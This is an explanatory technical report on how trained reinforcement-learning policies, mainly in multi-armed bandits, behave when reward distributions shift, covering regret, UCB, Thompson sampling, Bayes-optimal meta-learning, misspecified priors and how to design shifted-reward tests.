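# How reinforcement learning policies adapt when the reward distribution changes

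## What is a reward shift, and what does it mean to adapt to one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it a high score. At each step the agent observes something about its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network to increase the total reward. A reward shift is a change in how actions are rewarded, either between training and later use or while the agent is running. This report is about what the trained policy does after such a change.

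The bandit, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", is the simplest setting for this problem. The agent repeatedly picks one of several options, and each option gives rewards drawn from its own unknown distribution. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces one standard solution to 1933, when it was proposed for dividing effort between two arms of a clinical trial.

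Suppose a machine has two levers, which researchers call arms. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, and otherwise the reward is 0. The probability distribution of an arm's reward is its payout distribution. The agent isn't given these probabilities. It gets 100 pulls, which is its horizon (the number of steps it has in one task). Here the 100 pulls also make up one episode, a self-contained run after which the agent starts afresh. After each pull the agent sees only the reward from the arm it chose, so it can learn about B only by pulling B, which gives 0.3 less reward on average than pulling A. An agent that always pulls the arm with the best average so far can get stuck on a worse arm. Russo and colleagues simulated such an agent on a machine with three arms that gave rewards with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and it sometimes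 settled permanently on a poor arm after a couple of lucky early rewards.

Total reward is a bad way to score such an agent, because some machines pay more than others whatever the agent does. Collecting 60 from the machine above is a rather poor result. Collecting 28 from a machine whose levers pay 0.3 and 0.1 is a good one. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, therefore compares the agent with one that always pulls the best arm, and defines the shortfall as regret:

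$$R(T) = \mu^{*} \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

Here $T$ is the horizon, $\mu^{*}$ is the mean payout of the best arm, $a_t$ is the arm the agent chose at step $t$, and $\mu(a_t)$ is that arm's mean payout. If the agent pulls A 80 times and B 20 times, its regret is 0.7 × 100 − (80 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.4) = 70 − 64 = 6. Multiplying the 20 pulls of B by the gap of 0.3 gives the same result. Since the formula uses means rather than actual winnings, a lucky streak does not lower regret. The agent's choices still depend on chance, so experimenters usually average regret over many runs.

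### What can change

An action's payouts can change in mean, variance, distribution family or scale. Lever A's mean payout might drop from 0.7 to 0.4. The lever might instead pay exactly 0.7 every time, which keeps the mean but removes the variance. Its payouts might change family, from all-or-nothing to a bell curve with the same mean. Or every payout on the machine might grow tenfold, a change in scale. What the agent must do to adapt differs a lot between these changes.

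A change of reward function changes which outcomes are rewarded. Russo and colleagues' notation separates outcomes from rewards: an action produces an outcome $y$, and a function $r(y)$, representing the agent's preferences, turns the outcome into a reward. Suppose lever A drops an apple 70% of the time and a pear otherwise, while lever B drops an apple 40% of the time and a pear otherwise. If an apple gives a reward of 1 and a pear gives 0, this is the same machine as before. If those rewards are swapped, the levers behave exactly as they did, but B is now better, with an average reward of 0.6 against A's 0.3. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) gives a household example in which a robot trained to get apples serves a user who wants any fruit. In a plain bandit, the agent sees the reward but not the fruit, so it can't tell a changed reward function from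 a change in the levers' probabilities. The distinction starts to matter when the agent can also see the outcomes.

The task distribution, from which whole tasks are drawn, can also change. Experimenters often train one policy on thousands of machines, each with its own payouts. Suppose A is the better lever on 90% of the training machines, and B is the better lever on 90% of the test machines. Every test machine could have appeared in training, and only the mix is new. But a policy that starts with A and is slow to give it up, which made sense in training, will now miss out on a lot of reward before it switches to B.

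Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, count a change as a shift only when the mechanism that generates the data has changed, so random variation alone doesn't qualify. If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, their movement isn't a shift, however much the scene changes, but replacing that rule with random moves is. By the same reasoning, three zeros in a row from lever A don't by themselves amount to a shift. They occur by chance about once in every 37 sets of three pulls even when the machine hasn't changed, which is part of why an agent has trouble noticing a real change quickly.

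### When it changes, and what the agent can see of it

The same change can happen between training and test or during an episode. The experimenter may train a policy on machines where A is better and then test it on one where B is better, with the payouts constant throughout each episode. Or the levers may swap at pull 50. Wibowo and colleagues call the first case the out-of-distribution regime and the second the non-stationary regime, and they allow for both at once. They argue that a claim of robustness should state the regime as well as what changed. This seems right for rewards in particular, because an agent has no history to unlearn at the start of a test episode, while at pull 51 it has fifty observations that favor the lever that is now worse.

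Adapting to a shift also depends on what the agent can observe. Suppose a lamp on the machine lights up whenever the levers have swapped. Slivkins classifies such problems as contextual bandits, in which an observable context fully explains the change in payouts. A policy trained with the lamp can learn one rule for when it is on and another for when it is off. Without a lamp, the agent must infer the swap from its winnings, and some changes don't affect those. If B improves from 0.4 to 0.9 while the agent keeps pulling A, its winnings stay the same, even though it now earns 0.2 less per pull than it could. A deployed system may receive no reward signal at all. In the cases that Peng and colleagues study, the reward the user has in mind may differ from the training reward without the user knowing or the model detecting it. Their remedy is to ask the user, by showing what the robot would have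 done if some feature of the scene had been different.

"Out of distribution" has a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, test tasks were rare in training. For example, lever B was the better lever on 5% of training machines and is the better lever on all the test machines. Training still rewarded the policy for handling such tasks well, if only slightly. In the stronger sense, the test tasks never occurred in training, so training never rewarded or penalised the policy's behaviour on them, and that behaviour is whatever the network extrapolates. When payouts are continuous, no machine ever recurs exactly, so "never occurred" has to mean outside the training range, such as a test lever with a mean of 0.8 when no training lever had a mean above 0.5.

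### Ways to respond

A policy can perform well after a shift without responding to it, if its existing behaviour is still good. For example, always pulling A is a good policy on any machine where A is best.

In-context adaptation is a change of behaviour that comes from the observed history alone, with the network's weights frozen. Wibowo and colleagues count this use of history as adaptation. A frozen policy is a fixed rule, but a fixed rule can lead to different behaviour on different machines. For example, the rule "pull each lever ten times, then stay with whichever paid more" usually ends on A on one machine and on B on another. When the twenty trial pulls point to the right lever, this rule has a regret of 3 on either machine, while always pulling A has a regret of 0 on the first and 30 on the second. The adaptive rule therefore does worse when nothing has shifted, so training where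 nothing ever shifts gives no incentive to learn it. Training on many tasks so that a policy learns such a rule is known as meta-reinforcement learning. Gaya, Soulier and Denoyer (2021) point out in *Learning a Subspace of Policies for Online Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* that it needs variety in training, because the training algorithm needs some source of information about what may vary at test time.

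Weight adaptation means training the network further on the new rewards. It asks less of the original training, but Gaya and colleagues note that it may take many interactions with the new environment. Their own method sits awkwardly between the categories. It trains a continuous family of policies on a single environment, tries out a handful of them for an episode or so each in the new one, and keeps the best. The weights in use do change, though no further training takes place. (Their definition of the problem allows for a new reward function, but the test environments they describe alter physics, body shape, sensors and level layouts.)

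An agent may also recompute values from a model. Suppose it has learned how often each lever drops each fruit, and someone tells it that pears are now rewarded. It can calculate values of 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B and switch to B without pulling either lever again. Russo and colleagues describe the basic procedure, in which the agent estimates a model of outcomes from past data and then chooses the action with the highest expected reward under that model. This works when the reward function has changed and the agent knows the new one. If the levers have instead begun to drop different fruit, the model is out of date and the agent must sample again.

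Only some reward shifts require an agent to adapt. The table starts from the original machine and shows how much an agent would lose over 100 pulls if it always pulled A instead of adapting.

| Change | Mean payout of A and B afterwards | Best lever | Regret of always pulling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 and 0.4 | A | 0 |
| Means move apart | 0.9 and 0.2 | A | 0 |
| Variance disappears | 0.7 and 0.4 | A | 0 |
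| Payouts grow tenfold | 7 and 4 | A | 0 |
| Means swap | 0.4 and 0.7 | B | 30 |
| Pears pay instead of apples | 0.3 and 0.6 | B | 30 |

A reward shift can show that a policy adapts only if the shift changes the best action. When the means move apart or the payouts grow tenfold, the best action stays the same, so a policy that ignores rewards altogether could still score perfectly. Such shifts instead test robustness, which is whether good behaviour survives a disturbance. They can still expose a weakness. For example, a network that has only ever received payouts of 0 and 1 may behave oddly when it receives a 10.

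Outside bandits, working out whether the best policy has changed can take some care. In a gridworld experiment by Wibowo and colleagues, an agent walks across a 30 × 30 grid towards a target. Before the shift, it receives −0.0001 for each move, −10 for hitting an obstacle and +10 for reaching the target. Afterwards the rewards are −0.1, −1 and +1. A short route clear of obstacles is still the best way to the target, but a walk of more than ten steps now loses more reward than the target gives. If standing still carries no penalty, an agent far from the target does best to stay where it is. If standing still is penalized as much as moving, the agent should still walk. Whether the shift tests robustness or adaptation therefore depends on how standing still is scored.

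### Two yardsticks: UCB and Thompson sampling

To judge how well a policy adapts to a given bandit, experimenters usually compare it with two classical algorithms, upper confidence bound (UCB) and Thompson sampling. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), for example, uses both as baselines. On a stationary bandit with $K$ arms, each has expected regret of at most order $\sqrt{KT \log T}$ over $T$ pulls, so the average regret per pull shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. Neither needs training on earlier tasks.

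Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms treat each arm as if it were as good as the evidence so far plausibly allows. In the version that Slivkins presents, called UCB1, the agent tries every arm once and from then on pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\bar{\mu}_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log T}{n_t(a)}}$$

where $\bar{\mu}_t(a)$ is the arm's average payout so far and $n_t(a)$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as the pulls accumulate. With a horizon of 100, an average of 0.7 after 40 pulls of A gives 0.7 + 0.48 = 1.18, and an average of 0.4 after 10 pulls of B gives 0.4 + 0.96 = 1.36, so the next pull goes to B. The guarantee assumes independent draws from payout distributions that stay fixed and lie between 0 and 1. Within that range the family is irrelevant: the theorem that *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020)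 quotes from the original analysis holds for arbitrary distributions. Scale is another matter. *Extreme Value Monte Carlo Tree Search for Classical Planning* (2024) states the requirement as rewards between 0 and a known maximum $c$. If payouts grow tenfold and the formula stays as it is, the two values above become 7.48 and 4.96, the bonus hardly counts, and an arm with an unlucky start may wait a very long time for another try. Payouts a hundred times smaller would have the opposite effect, with the bonus swamping the averages and the agent spreading its pulls almost evenly. Payouts with no upper limit can also fall outside the original argument. Bell-curve payouts of unknown mean and variance needed a separate variant, UCB1-Normal, according to *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013). A trained policy that beats plain UCB1 after a change of scale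 has therefore beaten a miscalibrated opponent, unless the experimenter rescaled the bonus too.

Thompson sampling starts from a prior, which specifies how plausible each payout probability is before any pull. For payouts of 0 or 1, the usual prior is a beta distribution, which amounts to a running count of successes and failures for each arm. At every step the agent draws one plausible payout probability per arm from its current beliefs, pulls the arm with the highest draw, and adds the result to that arm's count. Russo and colleagues give an example in which the agent starts with all probabilities equally plausible, then sees 600 successes in 1,000 pulls of one arm, 400 in 1,000 of another and 2 in 5 of a third. It then picks the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The agent still sometimes picks the third arm because it has barely been tested. For payouts anywhere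 between 0 and 1, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) suggests flipping a coin whose chance of heads equals the payout and recording the flip.

A shift in the task distribution hurts Thompson sampling by making its prior inaccurate. Russo and colleagues simulated machines whose arms paid off on average 2%, 1% or 0.5% of the time. Thompson sampling learned faster and with less regret when its prior matched those machines than when its prior treated every payout probability as equally likely. A prior that gives some possibility zero weight is worse still, because no amount of evidence can raise that weight. The standard algorithm also assumes that payouts stay fixed during an episode. It explores less as it closes in on the best arm, so if another arm improves late in the episode, it may take a long time to detect the change.

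## Why does a trained policy depend on the rewards it was trained on?

Thompson sampling needs a prior, which is chosen by whoever sets up the algorithm. A neural network trained on many tasks isn't given a prior explicitly, but it ends up behaving roughly as if it had one that reflects how often different rewards came up in training. When the rewards shift, the policy still behaves according to the old prior.

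### How training tasks become a prior

Suppose a policy has memory, so its choice at each step can depend on every action and reward so far in the episode. Training draws a task $\theta$ from the task distribution $p(\theta)$, runs the policy on it for one episode, adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward, and repeats. Over many repetitions, this pushes up the average

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \;\middle|\; \pi, \theta\right]$$

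where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the horizon.

The policy doesn't observe $\theta$. It observes only the history $h$ of its actions and rewards. If two machines have produced the same history, the policy has to respond to both in the same way. The best it can do is to pick the action with the highest expected remaining reward, averaged over all the machines that could have produced $h$. Each machine should count in that average according to how often it turns up in training together with that history:

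$$p(\theta \mid h) \;\propto\; p(\theta) \prod_{s} p(r_s \mid a_s, \theta)$$

This is Bayes' rule, with the training frequencies $p(\theta)$ as the prior. The policy's own action probabilities cancel out because they depend on the history and not on $\theta$. The "remaining reward" includes what the policy can earn later by using what it finds out now, so the rule also determines how much to explore. A policy that makes the best choice at every history is Bayes-optimal for $p$, and no policy has a higher $J$. This holds even if the network never calculates a probability.

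The same rewards can call for different actions, depending on the mix of machines a policy was trained on. In the earlier example, one lever pays with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.4. Suppose A is the better lever on 90% of the training machines, and the first three pulls of A pay nothing. Three zeros have a probability of 0.3³ = 0.027 if A is the better lever and 0.6³ = 0.216 if it is the worse one, so the evidence is 8 to 1 against A. But the training mix is 9 to 1 for A, which leaves a 53% chance that A is better, so the policy should pull A again. After a fourth zero the chance falls to 36%, and the policy should switch. A policy trained on an even mix should switch after a single zero.

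The argument comes from theoretical work that Pedro Ortega and others published in 2019. It describes the policy with the highest possible $J$, but a real network may be too small to represent that policy, or training may fail to reach it. The argument also constrains the policy only at histories that occur in training. For any other history, Bayes' rule with the training prior is undefined, so the network has to extrapolate.

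### How closely trained networks match the Bayesian ideal

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested the argument on tasks simple enough to have an exact Bayesian solution. For each of ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all with 20-step episodes, the researchers trained ten recurrent networks, which carry a memory state from one step to the next. They compared each network with the exact solution over 500 episodes. For the bandits, they computed that solution with Gittins indices, which assign each arm a number that includes the value of learning more about it.

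The trained networks performed almost identically to the exact agents. Networks with different random starting weights behaved differently early in training and then converged on the same solution. In the episodes the paper illustrates, the networks kept matching the exact agents through step 30, ten steps beyond the training horizon. For bandits, the comparison used the difference in total reward, because several policies can be optimal. It therefore ignores deviations that don't reduce that total.

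Mikulik and colleagues also looked inside the networks. On a machine with all-or-nothing payouts, a Bayesian agent only needs to remember the counts that Thompson sampling keeps, a summary that statisticians call a sufficient statistic. The researchers could recover the Bayesian agent's summary and its choices from a network's memory state. Recovering the network's state from the Bayesian summary worked less well, and they suspect that the networks store more than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give a Bayesian agent the same counts, but they may leave a network in two different states. Not all of this structural evidence is strong, since the states of untrained networks often matched the Bayesian states about as well as those of trained ones. The researchers attribute this to large random networks, which tend to give every history its own state.

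Stricter tests in October 2026 gave less clear-cut results. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, studied the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which uses the type of network behind current language models. DPT reads a history of pulls from a machine and learns to predict that machine's best arm. With unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive network, it would provably become a posterior sampler, which for bandits means it would behave like Thompson sampling. The researchers tested real networks for two properties that any posterior sampler must have.

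The researchers changed each history without changing its sufficient statistic, either by sorting the pulls by reward or by replacing each arm's rewards with different numbers that had the same average. A posterior sampler's action probabilities shouldn't change, but DPT's shifted systematically in every setting, across 5,000 sampled machines per test and histories of 25 to 500 pulls.

The other test was whether the action probabilities form a martingale, meaning that their expected future value equals their current value. Suppose an agent picks arm A with probability 0.7 and simulates many continuations of the episode according to its own beliefs. Its probability of picking A at the end of them should still average 0.7. If the average were 0.8, the increase would be predictable, and the agent should already be picking A with probability 0.8. DPT can't simulate continuations because it doesn't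 predict rewards, so the test used two variants built to predict them. The first failed in every setting, and the second failed in all but two.

With 5,000 samples, even a small deviation gives a tiny p-value, so the p-values behind these failures show that deviations exist but not that they matter. A history of 500 pulls sorted by reward also practically never occurs in training, so the first test partly measures extrapolation. The first variant predicts the best arm together with that arm's reward, and an arm's reward given that it is the best tends to be higher than its reward on an ordinary pull. Feeding such predictions back in as ordinary pulls might make even an ideal learner fail. The second variant avoids this problem by predicting the next action and reward in a run of Thompson sampling, so its failures are better evidence. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt DPT and the first variant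 to ignore the order of the history, both still failed the reward-replacement test, so sensitivity to order does not explain those failures.

Both studies found that trained networks can earn about as much reward as a Bayesian agent on the kinds of tasks they were trained on. In Gaussian bandits, where payouts follow a bell curve, the second DPT variant's regret stayed close to that of Thompson sampling. Both studies also found signs that networks retain details a Bayesian agent would discard. These signs appeared in the memory state in the 2020 study and in the action probabilities in the 2026 study.

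But the two studies used different standards. Thompson sampling isn't Bayes-optimal, because it picks arms in proportion to its beliefs and doesn't plan around the horizon. A Bayes-optimal agent would fail the martingale test. It might be certain to pick A now but expect to switch to B in some possible futures, so its probability of picking A would fall below 1 on average. The networks also differed in architecture and training, since the recurrent ones learned from reward and the transformers from labelled examples. So the 2026 result doesn't refute the claim that reward-trained policies approach Bayes-optimal behaviour. It does show that high reward on training tasks isn't enough to establish Bayesian behaviour in general, which matters when the test histories will differ from the training ones.

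### When the best policy never explores

A wrong prior can do more than slow a policy down. Suppose a machine has a safe arm that always pays 0 and a risky arm. With probability $p$ the risky arm pays +1 on every pull, and otherwise it pays −1 on every pull. One pull reveals which kind it is. Over $T$ rounds, a policy that tries the risky arm once, and then stays with it or goes back to the safe arm, earns $T$ with probability $p$ and loses 1 otherwise. The trial is therefore worth

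$$pT - (1 - p)$$

on average, which is positive only if $p > 1/(T+1)$.

With $T = 10$ the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. If 5% of the training machines have a good risky arm, the expected value of the trial is 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45, so the best policy never tries it. If 90% of the test machines have a good risky arm, the expected value rises to 9 − 0.1 = 8.9, but a policy that only pulls the safe arm gets 0 every time on both good and bad machines, so its rewards don't reveal the change. Further training on the new machines won't help unless something makes the policy occasionally try the risky arm, because otherwise every episode has a reward of 0 and the training algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

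The opposite shift does much less damage. A policy trained with $p = 0.9$ tries the risky arm once on every machine. If only 5% of the test machines have a good risky arm, the policy earns 0.45 less per episode than one that never tries it. A policy that is too optimistic about unknown arms loses only a little reward before it corrects its estimate, whereas excessive pessimism can lose it nearly all the available reward.

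The risky arm was good on one training machine in twenty, but this policy still didn't try it because the horizon was too short. With $T = 20$ and the same 5%, the trial is worth 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, so the best policy tries the risky arm. Whether a policy explores therefore depends on the training horizon as well as the training rewards.

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out a richer version and trained networks on it. Their safe arm also pays 0, but the risky arm's payouts are noisy. In each episode its mean $\mu$ comes from a bell curve centred on −1, with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, and each payout varies around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. The first number controls how much the machines differ from each other, and the second controls how many pulls it takes to estimate the mean. If the agent pulls the risky arm $n$ times and then commits to whichever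 arm looks better, its expected total reward is

$$-n + \mathbb{E}\left[(T-n)\,\mu\,\Pr(\hat{\mu} > 0)\right]$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is its estimate of $\mu$. The first term is the price of the trial pulls, which cost 1 each on average. The second is what the agent earns afterwards if it decides to keep the risky arm.

Suppose first that there is no noise, so a single pull reveals $\mu$. With $\sigma_p = 0.5$, the risky arm is better on about 2% of machines, and exploring over 100 rounds is worth about −0.6. With $\sigma_p = 1$, it is better on about 16%, and exploring is worth about 7.3, but this falls to −0.25 if there are only 10 rounds. Noise adds a second reason not to explore, because identifying a good risky arm may take so many pulls that too few rounds remain to benefit from it, even when such arms are common. A sharp boundary separates the conditions in which the best policy explores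 from those in which it never does, and a longer horizon widens the range in which it explores.

Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks across a grid of values for $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$, then counted how often each one pulled the risky arm on test machines where it was always the worse choice. Whether a network explored roughly matched the theory's prediction for the values it was trained on. Networks from the non-exploring regime stayed with the safe arm even on machines where the risky one was better. Their internal activity settled into the same state on both kinds of machine, whereas the activity of a network from the exploring regime settled into one of two states depending on which arm was better.

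Near the boundary, chance determined which strategy a network learned. The researchers trained 1,000 networks with a horizon of 100 and different random starting weights, using settings just inside the regime where exploring is best. Some networks never pulled the risky arm, while others explored and learned. The two strategies earn almost the same there, and small changes to either reduce its reward, so training can get stuck on the worse one. Farther from the boundary, all the networks adopted similar strategies. Someone who trains only one network near such a boundary could conclude either that this kind of training produces adaptive policies or that it doesn't, so a fair test needs many training runs.

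### A preference that ignores visible information

In the safe-arm examples, the policy lacks information and doesn't gather it because the expected benefit is too small. Unbalanced training can also make a policy ignore information it already has. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which is about training long-running language-model agents, shows this with a tiny contextual bandit.

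At the start of each episode, the agent sees one of two contexts, (0.6, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.6), where the two numbers are the rewards for action 1 and action 2. The agent picks one action and receives its reward. The best rule is to pick action 1 in the first context and action 2 in the second, which always earns 0.6. This rule is best for any mix of the two contexts, so the Bayes-optimality argument gives no reason for the mix to matter.

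The mix of contexts affects training because the two contexts look so alike that almost everything the policy learns about one carries over to the other. The policy has two weights, which multiply the numbers in the context, and two biases, which raise or lower an action's probability in both contexts at once. It is trained with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward they bring. Suppose the first context appears in 80% of episodes. According to the paper's formulas, the log-odds of action 1 (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of action 2) initially rise at a rate of 0.076 in the first context and 0.074 in the second, where action 1 is the wrong choice. With an even mix, the changes shared by both contexts cancel, and the log-odds move in the right direction in each context at a rate of only 0.001.

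In theory, the policy trained on the unbalanced mix eventually recovers, because its weights can grow without limit until they outweigh the preference. But recovery can be very slow. In a simulation with the 80% mix, the policy still picked action 1 in both contexts after 800,000 updates. Adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, made the preference permanent.

Eleven policies were then trained with weight decay, each on a different mix of the two contexts, from 0% to 100% of the first, and tested on all eleven mixes. The policy trained on the balanced mix scored 0.5693 on every test mix, short of 0.6 because the score subtracts the weight penalty. Policies trained with 40% or 60% of the first context did almost as well on every mix. Those trained with 30% or less, or 70% or more, strongly preferred one action in both contexts, and their scores depended heavily on the test mix.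 Without the penalty, a policy that always picks action 1 earns 0.56 per episode when the first context appears 80% of the time and 0.44 when it appears 20% of the time.

This model has only four parameters, so it can't show how often large networks develop such preferences, but it separates two reasons why a policy might fail to adapt. A network that never tries the risky arm may be the best policy for its training tasks, in which case better optimization won't help and only different tasks or a longer horizon will. The policy that ignores its context is a bad solution even for its training tasks, and a more balanced mix or, without weight decay, enough further training can fix it.

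### What a wrong prior costs

*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) analyzes how much reward Thompson sampling can lose because its prior is wrong. It measures the distance between two priors by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of tasks. This distance runs from 0 for identical priors to 1 for priors with no tasks in common. If lever A is better on 90% of training machines and 10% of test machines, the distance is 0.8.

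Let $R(P, Q)$ be the expected total reward of Thompson sampling when the tasks come from $P$ and the algorithm uses $Q$ as its prior. If the mean payouts of the arms on any machine from $P$ differ by at most $B$, then

$$\left|R(P, P) - R(P, P')\right| \;\le\; 2\,B\,T^{2}\cdot \mathrm{TV}(P, P')$$

The idea of the proof is that a wrong prior makes the algorithm's beliefs wrong at each step, but on average at most twice as far off as the prior. Over $T$ steps, the probability that the algorithm ever acts differently than it would with the correct prior is therefore at most $2T$ times the distance between the two priors. Once it has acted differently, it may lose up to $B$ on each of the $T$ steps, which gives the second factor of $T$.

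Since the two totals can never differ by more than $BT$ anyway, the bound is vacuous once the distance reaches $1/(2T)$. For $B = 1$:

| Horizon | Largest possible loss | Bound at distance 0.001 | Bound at distance 0.01 | Vacuous from distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 200 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 0.0005 |

So with 100 pulls, the guarantee only covers shifts that move less than half a percent of the probability, which excludes almost any reward shift an experimenter would test. A better proof wouldn't remove the $T^2$ in general, because Simchowitz and colleagues constructed priors for which the loss is about $T^2/2$ times the distance, although these need far more arms than steps and a very small distance.

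The bound also covers some other algorithms, as long as a small change in beliefs causes only a small change in action probabilities. Bayes-optimal policies don't have this property. In the safe-arm example, the best policy goes from never trying the risky arm to always trying it as $p$ crosses 1/11. But there is a simple argument for them that gives a better bound. Let $\pi'$ be the policy with the lowest average regret on the training distribution $P'$, let $\pi$ be the best one on the test distribution $P$, and write $\varepsilon$ for the distance between $P$ and $P'$. If the arms' means differ by at most $B$ on every machine, regret on any one machine lies between 0 and $BT$, so switching between the two distributions changes any fixed policy's average regret by at most $BT\varepsilon$. Therefore

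$$\mathrm{Reg}_{P}(\pi') \le \mathrm{Reg}_{P'}(\pi') + BT\varepsilon \le \mathrm{Reg}_{P'}(\pi) + BT\varepsilon \le \mathrm{Reg}_{P}(\pi) + 2BT\varepsilon$$

With 100 pulls and a distance of 0.01, the loss is at most 2, while the bound for Thompson sampling is 200. The first bound is informative only at distances below 0.5. If the policy is not optimal on its training tasks, the shortfall adds to the loss. The safe-arm shift from 5% to 90% has a distance of 0.85, so neither bound rules out a total loss, and the actual loss was 8.9 out of a possible 10. When the test tasks never occurred in training, the distance is 1 and this kind of argument gives no guarantee.

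Distance also doesn't show which part of the prior is wrong. Simchowitz and colleagues ran Thompson sampling on machines with six arms, in two groups of three with strongly correlated rewards within each group, and allowed only ten pulls per episode. A version that estimated only the arms' average rewards from earlier episodes soon beat one with a generic prior, but it levelled off well below a version that also estimated the correlations. After 5,000 exploratory episodes, that third version performed nearly as well as one given the true prior. If a reward shift changes the correlations between arms, a policy may therefore lose reward even though each arm's own reward distribution is the same as in training.

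### What a wrong payout family costs

Besides misjudging which machines are common, an agent can be wrong about the payouts on a given machine, for example by expecting less noise than there is. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) analyses this error for KL-UCB, a refined version of UCB that is tuned to a particular payout family. When the family is right, KL-UCB's expected regret grows only with the logarithm of the horizon $T$, and no consistently good algorithm can have a slower rate of growth. But if KL-UCB assumes bell-curve payouts with a known variance, and the best arm's true variance is larger than assumed, expected regret can grow as a power $T^r$. As the mismatch increases, $r$ gets arbitrarily close to 1, where the agent loses nearly a constant amount per pull. At a horizon of 10,000, the logarithm is about 9 while $T^{0.9}$ is about 4,000 (leaving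 out constant factors).

In their analysis, this most likely happens when the best arm has a few bad results at the start, the algorithm gives them too much weight, and it rarely pulls that arm from then on. Exploring more than the standard theory recommends gives some protection, but it increases regret when the assumed family was right.

The theorem is about a hand-designed algorithm, but training on low-noise rewards should create a similar weakness in a network. Suppose two arms give average rewards of 0.7 and 0.4, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1, and a policy pulls each arm once and then stays with the one that gave the higher reward. It picks the wrong arm about 1.7% of the time, and its expected regret over 100 pulls is about 0.8. If the standard deviation rises to 0.5 with the same means, it picks the wrong arm about 34% of the time and its expected regret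 rises to about 10. The better arm hasn't changed, so a policy that always pulls it would still have no regret. The shift hurts only a policy that uses its rewards to choose an arm, because it has learned to commit after too few pulls for the new noise level.

### Bounds that separate rewards from the rest of the task

Total variation lumps every kind of change together. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, instead uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are that can be split into parts. Liu bounds how far the average return on test tasks can fall below that on the training tasks. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count less, the part of the bound that comes from the shift is

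$$\frac{\sqrt{2D}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $D$ is the divergence between training and test tasks. It is at most the sum of three contributions, from the starting states, from the way actions change the state, and from the rewards. The last two are multiplied by the number of steps. If only the rewards have changed, the other contributions are zero, so the bound can identify a reward shift as the source of the problem.

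The bound is again weak. The largest possible discounted return is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is vacuous once $D$ reaches 0.5. If a machine's levers swap from 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.7, the rewards add about 0.19 to $D$ per step, which takes it past 0.5 by the third step. If rewards are deterministic, any change in them makes the divergence infinite. The bound also concerns return rather than regret, so a general fall in payouts counts as a loss even if the policy adapts perfectly.

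Liu's second result is a bound that avoids the infinite divergence. It applies to policies that train on a broad set of tasks and later face only a narrow part of it. The bound can loosen as training tasks are added, if few of the new ones resemble the test tasks. A looser bound doesn't prove that the policy gets worse, but the safe-arm example shows how it could. With a horizon of 10, if 100 of 1,000 training machines have a good risky arm, trying the risky arm is worth 0.1 on average, so the best policy explores. Adding another 1,000 machines that all have bad risky arms lowers the average value of a trial to −0.45, so the best policy no longer tries the risky arm on any machine.

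## How is a test with shifted rewards built?

The theoretical bounds are vacuous for most shifts an experimenter would want to test, so finding out what a trained policy does after the reward shifts requires an experiment. The experimenter has to decide what to change, by how much, when, whether to tell the agent, and what to keep the same.

### What to change and what to keep the same

A drop in score after a reward shift is evidence about rewards only if nothing else has changed. Wibowo and colleagues provide a useful checklist of what else there is. They split the probability of a single step into five factors:

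$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, o)\; p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(r \mid s, a, s')$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $o$ is what the agent observes of it, $a$ is the action, $s'$ is the next state and $r$ is the reward. Each factor can change while the others stay the same, though the first can change only at the start of an episode. A robot might start in a different room (a change in the starting state), get a tilted camera (observations), run on a chip that rounds more coarsely (the implementation of the policy) or walk on a wet floor (dynamics). In a reward shift, only the last factor changes, so the same action in the same state with the same outcome earns a different reward. On the machine that drops fruit, rewarding pears instead of apples is a reward shift, while making lever A drop more pears is a change in dynamics.

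Whether a test counts as changing the reward depends on what the experimenter includes in the state. Wibowo and colleagues classify a moved target as a change of starting state, because the agent is still rewarded for reaching the target. But an agent that can't see the target can detect the move only through a change in where it gets rewards. Of the eleven earlier studies they classify, only one changed the reward rule, and it also changed the dynamics. They chose those studies as illustrations, so the count isn't a survey of the field.

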